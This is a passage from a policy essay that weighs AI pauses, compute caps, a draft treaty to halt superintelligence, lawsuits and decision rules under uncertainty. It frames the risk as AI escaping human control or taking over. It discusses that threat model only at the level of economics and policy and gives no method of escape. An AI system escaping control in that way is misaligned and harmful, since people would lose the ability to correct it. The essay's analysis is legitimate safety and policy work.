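In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) finds even the waiting period absurdly short. He supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and the measures Anthropic has adopted so far provide far less time than that. In contrast, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping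 the share of computing power devoted to capabilities research would add about a year.

### When another month of delay pays

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out when a longer pause lowers the risk of catastrophe and when it raises it. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. He takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, including a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed and a 75% probability of catastrophe. He treats these as judgements and notes that other forecasters and surveys give much lower probabilities.

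In the formal model, operating an existing AI system carries some danger every month, and each step to a more capable system adds further danger. A pause stops these steps, but existing systems keep operating. Meanwhile, safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later systems less dangerous.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard added up over time is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386.

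Three quantities determine whether to wait. A is the hazard still ahead, the total that remains between now and the end of the period. The hazard of standing still, w, is the monthly danger from operating the current model during a pause. The learning rate, m, is approximately the fraction of all later hazard that a month of safety research removes. If the lab resumes the same path after the pause, another month of delay lowers the danger when

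m × A > w

At the start of the period, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.00235, because the first model is not very dangerous. If the lab moves the computing power it was using for capabilities research into safety research, m is about 0.186. The left side is then 0.258, more than a hundred times the right side.

A 12-month pause at this point cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 15%. A year of learning multiplies all later hazard by e^(−0.186 × 12), or about 0.107, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.149. Operating the first model for the extra year adds 0.011, which brings the total hazard to 0.160.

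The fall to 15% for a pause with more safety research depends on a guess about what safety work can achieve. Gan chose the learning rate so that a year's pause with the usual amount of safety research would cut the probability from 75% to 40%, because the AI Futures Project had judged that a strict safety regime could achieve such a cut. The fall to 15% is therefore not independent evidence that pauses work.

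The condition itself is more useful, because it does not require the absolute probability of catastrophe. If every hazard were a tenth as large, A and w would both shrink to a tenth, which would not change whether the inequality holds. With Gan's figures for the start of the period, a month of delay reduces the danger if safety research removes more than about 0.17% of the later hazard. A regulator who doesn't know whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 75% might still be confident that research would remove more than that. But the regulator would need the absolute probability to judge whether the reduction is worth its cost.

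The advantage of waiting disappears towards the end of the period. Models are then more dangerous to operate, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. What the lab does with its computers also matters:

| Use of the lab's computing power during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Hazard saved per month at the start | Pausing stops paying after month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | Half the usual | 0.057 | 14.8 |
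| Safety research keeps its usual share | Usual | 0.117 | 15.9 |
| Capabilities share moves to safety research | 2.16 times the usual | 0.255 | 16.7 |

Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. If the hazard stayed at its final level, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70%.

Bostrom's contrary advice, to pause briefly near the end, assumes that safety research speeds up as models improve. Gan tests a version of that idea and finds that if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing at the start. Neither assumption makes a noticeable difference without the other.

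### What growing computing power does to the result

The condition above assumes that the lab resumes development at its old speed. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, and in Gan's scenario it doubles every six months. A lab that resumes with more computing power can use the extra to catch up or to make development safer.

If the lab uses the extra power to catch up, it spends less time operating each of the later, more dangerous models. Gan finds that this can make a pause worthwhile even if nobody learns anything. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 of hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the model in operation during the wait is already too dangerous.

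The result depends on the model's assumption that moving from one level of capability to the next is equally dangerous however fast the lab does it. Supporters of pauses should not rely on this assumption. If a rapid jump is more dangerous than a gradual one, as people who worry about hardware overhang believe, catching up could add more danger than it removes.

The lab could instead resume at its old pace. After a year's wait it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow the original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half. Gan calls this policy "learn-then-replay". During the first year all the computing power goes to safety research, and afterwards safety research gets everything that development doesn't need.

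Gan uses this policy to ask whether a regulator could promise both that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no advance will come more than 12 months late, which is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up. In the scenario, safety research has to divide the final model's hazard by about 57 to get it below the ceiling. Even with every computer devoted to safety, that takes at least 17 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. But if safety research is half as productive as Gan initially assumes, it would take at least 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

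This applies a worst-case test to the productivity of research. A regulator who cannot rule out a productivity below 57% of the assumed value cannot guarantee both promises. If the regulator can rule out anything below 69%, learn-then-replay guarantees both, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the lab's services over five years and get nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed value, the lab needs only seven and a half months of initial learning and customers lose 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research therefore reduces what customers lose to precaution, which is another reason to gather that evidence before deciding on a long pause.

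A lab can also do more safety research without pausing, by taking computing power from customers while capabilities research continues on schedule. In the main example of a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Someone who proposes a pause should compare it with this milder measure as well as with doing nothing.

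### A task that fits the time

A pause has a real chance of removing a worst case only if people use it to finish work that would otherwise not get done. Six weeks might be enough to close known gaps in a company's security, but would not be enough to learn how to control superintelligent AI. Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough for that, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development.

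A proposal should therefore name the question that researchers are meant to answer and explain why they can answer it in the time available. It should also let them keep working with the models they need to study. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a waiting period during which a developer may continue training a new model but may use it only for safety testing. Blocking the next round of training too would let improved methods accumulate and encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could permit early use in an emergency, for example if a new model were needed to stop a harmful one.

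### Dates and milestones

Setting a fixed end date limits the cost of a pause, but the date may arrive before the work is finished. Tying the end to a milestone instead ensures that the work is finished before the pause ends, but the pause could last indefinitely if nobody knows how to reach the milestone.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits of the second kind. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers would agree not to pass a certain level of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Larsen, Lifland and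 Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For example, a model trained never to use the letter Z might score badly and still be extremely capable.

Combining a set end date with a review works better for the bounded-cost rule. The pause ends on that date unless a reviewer finds that a stated task is unfinished and that more time would probably finish it. Each extension must meet the cost condition again. Anthropic's delay is due for review in January, but the company itself decides whether its progress is good enough. An outside reviewer would make the promise more credible, particularly if competitors were gaining ground by then.

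### Which rivals have to join?

The longer a pause lasts, the more rivals have to take part. A one-year pause by American companies would use up a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers, so those developers would have to join or slow down for some other reason. Developers who are several years behind can stay outside the agreement at first.

The size of the lead is in dispute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that a pause in research would not give this up. Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate or steal. Even so, Lifland thinks the United States cannot get the years it needs without an international agreement.

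Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the opposing argument. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when the more careful company gets there first and 60% when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. The disagreement is partly about whether one company's halt would delay anything. It would cause very little delay if competitors would get there at almost the same time anyway, but it might cause considerable delay if they depend heavily on the company's discoveries.

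Suppose the close rivals do join, and the leading American and Chinese developers stop capabilities research for a year, with a defined programme of safety work and a review at the end. American income would be just under 1% lower, as with a one-year licensing delay, a serious but not ruinous loss. If the safety work halved the danger in every later year, the pause would break even at an annual chance of about 0.016% that everyone dies, before counting delayed medicines. If the safety work removed only a hundredth of the danger, the break-even chance would be about 0.8%.

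## Applying the rule to compute caps and indefinite halts

A compute cap limits the number of operations used to train a model, as a substitute for limiting what the model can do. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, but the number of operations is easier to estimate, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

### Counting operations and watching chips

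To enforce a cap, inspectors need to know how many chips a developer has, how fast they run and what they are doing. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ operations can therefore ignore small groups of chips and watch the large ones. Large groups are hard to hide because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies can make.

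The cost of a cap depends on its level. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁷ operations to train. A cap of 10²⁸ would cost almost nothing until developers were ready for a run that large, which would take about 17 months if their runs grew fivefold each year. A cap of 10²⁷ would prevent larger runs but still let developers improve their models through better methods. Under a cap of 10²⁴, any new general-purpose model would at first be much worse than the existing ones, so the cap would work like a halt. In all three cases, people could keep using existing models unless the law forbade that too.

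### Why a cap has to keep falling

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress as the extra capability that a fixed amount of compute provides. Developers who obey a compute cap can therefore still build better models each year, and people who want to evade it need fewer chips to reach a given capability.

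If the best existing model took 10²⁷ operations, this is how long it would take for better algorithms to undo a fixed cap:

| Event | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year | Falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under a cap of 10²⁶ match the best existing model | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| Developers under a cap of 10²⁴ match it | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
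| Sixteen H100s can train such a model in a week | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

Without limits on research, a fixed cap is a pause of unknown length. To preserve the cap's effect, a government must keep lowering it and eventually monitor hardware that small businesses and hobbyists own. *The Closing Window* concludes that controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

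Progress might be slower under a cap than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years (2.7-fold a year) with a possible gain of only 20-fold (1.35-fold a year) for very small training runs. But those runs used about 10¹⁶ operations, a hundred million times fewer than a cap of 10²⁴ would allow, so the result may not apply to runs near the cap. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress at once, and a regulator might get little warning of the next such jump.

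### The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also welcomed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades.

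The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could keep their existing models but could not give them more than 10²³ operations of further training. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

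Scher and colleagues chose a cap slightly below the training compute of good models in August 2025, partly to leave room for better algorithms. Based on the estimates in *The Closing Window*, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of between 4 and 235 in the 16 months since then. If the factor is 235, the cap would now have to be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to have the same effect, which is below the level at which the treaty's monitoring starts.

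Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared site that inspectors can visit. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into better AI chips, though people could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which makes this more feasible than it sounds. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think a cap cannot last unless research is restricted too.

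Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that never joined, so both the plan itself and cheating create a danger of war. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial AI, surrender America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, create some openings for authoritarian control, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept all this because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that nuclear regulators impose strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison shows that a 10% risk is far outside normal practice, but not that decades without better AI would be justified.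 A country that closes an unsafe reactor can get its electricity elsewhere, while there may be no substitute for what more capable AI would have done.

They also concede that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They plan for a longer one because nobody knows how hard the safety problems are, and leaders could decide later that a shorter halt was enough. But under the draft's voting rules, the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the limits, so either could prolong the halt against the other's wishes. A test of the treaty against the bounded-cost condition should therefore assume the longest halt that either government might insist on.

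### What each extra year costs

The earlier growth example gives a rough idea of what would be lost by staying with existing models. In that example, the economy grows by 3% a year with them and by 4% with ever better AI. Suppose growth with existing models drops to 2% after ten years, when people have run out of new uses for them, and that better AI would have saved 10 million lives a year.

A ten-year halt then costs each American about $44,000 in total at today's income. If a life is worth $10 million, the halt breaks even on income alone when it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.44 percentage points. Longer halts have to achieve much more:

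| Length of halt | Income lower in the final year by | Required fall in extinction risk, counting income only | Counting income and delayed medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9% | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 years | 25% | 2.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 30 years | 38% | 4.8 points | 8.5 points |
| 50 years | 58% | 13.2 points | 19.4 points |

On these assumptions, a halt of up to about 33 years would be worthwhile if it permanently removed a 10% danger. The table excludes future generations, whose interests would usually favour a longer halt. Its figures also apply only if the danger has fallen by the time the halt ends. A halt that only postponed extinction would give people alive today more years of life, but it would not save the people alive when extinction came.

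The cost of a halt also rises each year. The first year has to lower the risk by 0.13 points to justify its cost, and the thirtieth by 0.45 points, so a halt can pass the test when it begins and fail it later.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed the call. They include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

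The signatories want to ban less than Scher and colleagues do. The organisers' press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools that could help solve pressing problems. If developers could safely build everything short of superintelligence, society would lose only the benefits superintelligence could add to those tools. A ban on superintelligence alone would then do much better on all three cost limits than a compute cap of 10²⁴.

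Developers can't tell before a training run how capable the model will be, so a law would have to stop them at some margin short of superintelligence. If that margin were wide enough, the ban would amount to the MIRI treaty. The Statement doesn't specify the margin, and until someone does, nobody can tell whether the prohibition satisfies the bounded-cost condition.

The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague. A "broad" consensus might mean 60% of scientists or 95%, and it is unclear which scientists would count. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The scientific condition clearly does not hold yet.

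thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% of the public agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% have not ruled out superintelligence for ever, but many of them would need persuading. Requiring both conditions makes the wait longer. If each had an independent 10% chance of being met each year, the average wait would be ten years for one and almost fifteen for both.

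### A lawsuit to freeze five companies

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies cannot reliably control their systems. To show the possible scale of harm, they cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

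The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Specifically, no company could develop or deploy a system more capable than its own best one on the day of the filing (EconoTimes, 2026, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*). The companies also could not let AI systems independently carry out or direct research into more capable ones.

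This would cap capability itself, so better algorithms could not erode the cap. But the court would need a way to decide whether one model is more capable than another, for example when a new model is better at chemistry and worse at writing. The order would also freeze each company at its own level, so a company that was behind on 12 November would have to stay behind.

In its first years the order would probably satisfy the limits on self-inflicted catastrophe and on neglect of other dangers, since existing products could stay on the market and the loss of income would still be small. It does less well when the sacrifice is compared with the harm prevented, because it binds only five companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. After that, Americans would still be paying for the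 order, but it would no longer hold back the most capable AI in the world. California courts can modify or end an injunction when the facts change materially, which might well include a rival overtaking the five companies.

Two other legal actions ask for less. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI could comply by accepting an overseer, so the request is closer to licensing. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Since nobody knows how to ensure that, such an order might halt this kind of development indefinitely.

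### The Manchester Compact

Countries can also negotiate about AI without seeking a halt. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims, which are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

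Nothing in this list caps compute or stops development. Openness and outside checks would cost about as much as the safety duties that some American states already impose, far below the first two limits. Whether they are worth the money depends, as with those duties, on how much they reduce the danger. The aim that people can always step in costs little as a principle, but it could become much more expensive if governments made it a legal condition for building more powerful systems. Developers would then have to prove something that, according to the AI Security Institute, nobody can yet prove.

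### Why a halt might pass

A defender of an indefinite halt can point out that existing models would stay in use and that exemptions could protect medical AI. On the table's assumptions, average income would still double over 30 years, although it would more than triple without the halt. Hardly anyone would call a doubling of income a catastrophe, and governments would have more money than they have now to deal with other dangers.

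Most of what society gives up under a halt would also be delayed rather than lost. If researchers solve the safety problems in 2050, people can have the benefits of superintelligence from then on, whereas extinction is permanent. The largest losses come in the later decades, when governments should know more about the danger and could lift the halt.

Maximin also favours a halt more clearly than it favours milder measures such as audits and short pauses, which leave extinction possible. A worldwide halt that worked would rule out extinction by superintelligence for as long as it lasted. Scher and colleagues add that it would hold back other dangers, including misuse and mass unemployment, so people who doubt that AI will turn against humans might still support it.

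### Why it might fail

The promise that people could keep today's AI is less secure than it was in 2025. Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models were too weak to speed up AI research much. They warned that once models could automate a substantial part of that research, governments would have to control their use as well as their training, which would be more invasive. Frontier companies now use their models for this research, which is why Anthropic introduced its 14-day wait. A halt that began today might have to restrict existing AI, and would then cost more than the table suggests.

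The deaths are harder to dismiss than the lost income. If better AI would save 10 million lives a year, a 30-year halt would lead to 300 million deaths, several times as many as the Second World War. The halt would then itself be a catastrophe, even if everyone else got richer. A defender of the halt can reply that the 10 million is a guess and that exemptions for medicine would reduce it, but should then say what figure would be too high.

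Enforcement must also succeed everywhere, which brings risks of war and authoritarian control, and it must succeed every year. If the treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. Safety research done before the collapse would still be useful, but there might not be enough of it.

The conditions for lifting the halt may never be met. In that case the benefits are lost rather than delayed, and the permanence of extinction is no longer a reason to prefer the halt, because the halt is permanent too. Bostrom compares proceeding now with never proceeding, and given his assumptions about medicine, even a 90% risk of extinction does not justify never proceeding. Those assumptions are generous, but much smaller benefits also add up if people forgo them for ever.

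Governments could limit the loss by making the halt expire after, say, five years unless they renew it, and by applying the cost test at each renewal. The MIRI treaty has a review every three years, but the halt continues unless both leading powers agree to relax it. Reversing that default would fit the bounded-cost condition much better, but one impatient government could then end the halt for everyone.

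### If catastrophe is likely

Many supporters of a halt think catastrophe is likely, and they don't need maximin to justify one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% and thinks a halt would halve it expects a reduction of 25 percentage points. That is more than the table shows is needed for even a 50-year halt, so expected value favours the halt. Maximin is also the wrong rule for someone who has a probability they trust. When Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of extinction, they are making an expected-value argument too, though to complete it they would have to weigh the cost of the halt against the risk.

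The superforecasters' median risk estimate of 0.38% is too low to justify even the ten-year halt in the table, which has to lower the risk by 1.7 percentage points. The median of 5% among AI researchers could justify that halt if it removed about a third of the risk, but could not justify a 30-year halt.

Maximin can change the decision only for someone who cannot tell whether the probability is high enough. That person can reasonably argue that the loss from a ten-year halt is bounded. To defend a halt with no end date, they would have to say how long it might last and when they would give it up.

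## A worked comparison of four options under several decision rules

Estimates of what a restriction on AI would cost or prevent vary so widely that they can hide how the decision rules themselves work. The figures in this table are invented, and they are not evidence about real AI:

| Option | If AI is dangerous | If AI is benign |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | −1,000 | +100 |
| Licensing | −400 | +95 |
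| Temporary pause | −150 | +85 |
| Indefinite halt | −100 | −20 |

The points measure how much better or worse off society is than today, and every point is worth the same. Licensing catches some dangerous models and slightly slows the benign ones. The pause gives researchers time to fix more problems but causes a longer delay. The halt protects best, but if AI would have been benign, society pays for enforcement and gets nothing in return. The table has no row for a compute cap, which can work like a pause or a halt depending on its level.

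Suppose a regulator judges the dangerous case credible but cannot assign it a probability. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, by the economist Charles Manski (2026), explains that decision theorists agree one should reject an option if another is never worse and sometimes better. That principle eliminates none of the options here, because each stricter measure does better if AI is dangerous and worse if it is benign. The regulator needs a further rule, and theorists disagree about which one to use.

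### Maximin with and without a cost limit

Every option has its worst outcome in the dangerous case. The halt's −100 is the least bad of these, so maximin selects the halt. It would still select the halt if the halt's figure in the benign case were −99 instead of −20.

Suppose the bounded-cost condition lets the regulator give up at most 25 points in the benign case, compared with having no new rule. Licensing gives up 5 points, the pause 15 and the halt 120. The halt therefore fails the condition, and the pause has the best worst-case outcome of the remaining options.

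Sunstein's two questions about size support this result. Moving from licensing to the pause improves the worst case by 250 points and gives up another 10. Moving from the pause to the halt improves it by only 50 and gives up another 105. Licensing, the milder measure, provides about 70% of the pause's protection and gives up a third as much. The pause still looks better, because getting the other 30% means giving up only 10 more points.

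### Minimax regret

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same case. If AI is dangerous, the best result is −100, from the halt, so the regret for having no new rule is 900. If AI is benign, the best result is +100, so the regret for the halt is 120.

| Option | Regret if AI is dangerous | Regret if AI is benign | Largest regret |
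|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Licensing | 300 | 5 | 300 |
| Temporary pause | 50 | 15 | 50 |
| Indefinite halt | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The pause also wins under minimax regret. In this table, regret in the benign case is the quantity that the bounded-cost condition limits. Minimax regret counts a lost benefit and an avoidable harm equally, while the bounded-cost rule caps the lost benefit and then compares the remaining options only by harm.

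*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a weakness of maximin that minimax regret avoids. When one scenario is terrible whatever the planner does, maximin bases the whole decision on tiny differences within that scenario. Suppose we add a natural pandemic that AI barely helps to fight, with outcomes of −2,000 under no new rule, −2,001 under licensing, −2,002 under the pause and −2,010 under the halt. Maximin now selects no new rule because its outcome is one point better than licensing's. The bounded-cost rule goes wrong in the same way unless the regulator notices that the difference is trivial. Minimax regret still selects the pause.

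Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. Choosing by the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and choosing by regret gave 0.329.

But minimax regret has an odd defect too, because an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a state-funded crash programme to build AI faster, worth +400 if AI is benign and −1,500 if it is dangerous. The best benign result is now 400, so the pause's largest regret rises to 315 and licensing's to 305. Licensing now wins, although the crash programme has a largest regret of 1,400 and so would never be selected. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a planner's approval could exploit this.

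The bounded-cost rule has the same defect if the regulator measures sacrifices against the best option on the list. Compared with the crash programme's +400, every other option gives up at least 300 points, which exceeds the limit of 25. The regulator can prevent this by always measuring the sacrifice against the option of no new rule.

Manski points out that when a planner can divide people between two treatments, minimax regret favours a mixture. If outcomes here were proportional to the split, pausing 77% of AI work and halting the other 23% would reduce the largest regret from 50 to about 39. That assumption is reasonable for patients but doubtful for a catastrophe that a single developer could cause.

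### Equal probabilities and expected value

A regulator who treats the two cases as equally likely can average each row. The pause has the highest average at −32.5, followed by the halt at −60, licensing at −152.5 and no new rule at −450.

The result depends on how the regulator lists the cases, as with any use of the principle of insufficient reason. If the regulator splits the dangerous case into three equally bad kinds of catastrophe and keeps the benign case as one, the chance of danger becomes 75%. The halt then averages −80 and the pause −91.25, so the halt ranks first.

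If the regulator does have a probability, expected value is the natural rule. Let p be the probability that AI is dangerous. The expected value of no new rule is

−1,000p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 1,100p

and the expected value of licensing is

−400p + 95(1 − p) = 95 − 495p

They are equal when 100 − 1,100p = 95 − 495p. Rearranging gives 605p = 5, so p is about 0.83%. Licensing is better above that probability, and no new rule is better below it. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these ranges:

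| Probability that AI is dangerous | Option with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below 0.83% | No new rule |
| 0.83% to 3.85% | Licensing |
| 3.85% to 67.7% | Temporary pause |
| Above 67.7% | Indefinite halt |

The pause has the widest range, but people could disagree about whether the danger is above its lower end of 3.85%, or 1 in 26. A regulator who knows very little may be confident that the danger is below two-thirds but unable to say that it is above 3.85%. On these figures, wrongly choosing the pause loses fairly little. Choosing it instead of licensing would lose 7.4 points of expected value if the true figure were 1%, compared with the 120 points lost by choosing licensing instead of the pause if it were 50%.

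### Hurwicz's pessimism weight

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between maximin and its optimistic opposite, maximax, in a series of short notes in 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The chooser multiplies the value of each option's worst outcome by a weight, α, multiplies the value of its best outcome by 1 − α, and adds the results. An α of 1 gives maximin and an α of 0 gives maximax. Some writers apply the weight to the best outcome instead, as TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) do with their coefficient of optimism, so weights are directly comparable only between sources that use the same definition.

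In this table, each option does worst if AI is dangerous and best if it is benign. Hurwicz's formula is therefore the expected-value formula with the pessimism weight α in place of p, and the cut-offs are the same. A regulator would choose licensing if α were 2%, the pause if it were 30%, and the halt if it were 80%.

The probability, though, is a belief about AI that should change with evidence, while the weight is an attitude towards not knowing. The cut-offs would also differ if the table had a middle case, such as AI that causes serious but limited accidents, because expected value would count that case and Hurwicz's rule would ignore it.

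### Changing one number at a time

All these results depend on the pause's figures of −150 and +85, and people who oppose pauses dispute both. They might say that a reckless rival would take the lead during the pause, making the dangerous outcome −900, or that the pause would delay important medical advances, making the benign outcome only +40.

| Change to the table | Maximin | Bounded-cost rule | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities |
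|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Halt | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| Pause is −900 if AI is dangerous | Halt | Licensing | Halt | Halt |
| Pause is +40 if AI is benign | Halt | Licensing | Pause | Pause |
| Pause and halt are both −900 if AI is dangerous | Licensing | Licensing | Licensing | Licensing |

With the reckless rival, the pause is worse than licensing in both cases, so every sensible rule rejects it. The bounded-cost rule then selects licensing, while minimax regret and equal probabilities select the halt. That switch to the halt assumes that the rival would respect a halt but ignore a pause, which could be true if an international agreement covered the halt but not the pause. If the rival ignored both, all four rules would select licensing.

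The medical objection instead leaves the pause's protection unchanged but raises what it gives up to 60 points, which is over the limit of 25. Minimax regret and equal probabilities still select the pause, although under equal probabilities its lead over the halt shrinks to 5 points. The pause now has the highest expected value only at probabilities between about 18% and 55%. So a regulator who chose licensing because of the medical losses would be relying on the 25-point limit and would have to defend it.

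### What could justify a limit of 25?

In the original table, the rule selects the pause at any limit from 15 to just under 120 points, so the exact limit hardly matters. It selects no new rule below 5 points, licensing from 5 to just under 15, and the halt at 120 or more. After the medical change, however, it selects the pause only if the limit is at least 60, so limits of 25 and 60 lead to different policies.

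One way to justify a limit is to start from the total a country could give up without serious hardship. Suppose that total is 100 points, and the country faces four uncertain catastrophes that deserve the same treatment. Dividing the points equally gives a limit of 25 for each. With seven such catastrophes, the limit would be about 14, which would rule out even the original pause. This argument needs a defensible list of catastrophes and a reason to divide the points equally, but people can at least examine both.

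A fixed limit on the sacrifice ignores how much protection it provides. If the dangerous outcome were −10,000 under every option except the halt, a limit of 25 would still exclude the halt, which seems wrong. The regulator could instead require a minimum amount of protection for each point given up. Moving from licensing to the pause provides 25 points of protection per point given up, while moving from the pause to the halt provides about half a point.

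But a minimum ratio implies a probability. Someone who demands at least one point of protection for each point given up will choose as if the chance of danger were 50%. Someone who demands 30 will choose as if it were about 3.2%, and will stop at licensing. A regulator who says that nobody knows the probability should be wary of presenting such a ratio as neutral. The limit based on how much society can bear to give up is cruder, but it avoids this problem, which is a good reason to use it.

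Whatever the method, the regulator should set the limit before seeing which options it excludes. Otherwise it is too easy to choose 50 to keep the pause or 10 to exclude it.

### Farber's survey of the rules

In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the law professor Daniel Farber (2022) surveys methods for dealing with catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, and gives runaway AI as an example. He calls maximin "a blunt tool", particularly where precaution is expensive or forgoes large opportunities. He finds no consensus on a replacement.

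Farber sees several advantages in a weighted rule like Hurwicz's. Officials must specify the best and worst outcomes worth considering and how pessimistic to be in balancing them. Politicians and the public can understand these questions and see the value judgement involved. In an earlier article, *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) suggested that a central office could publish benchmark weights and examine any agency that departed from them.

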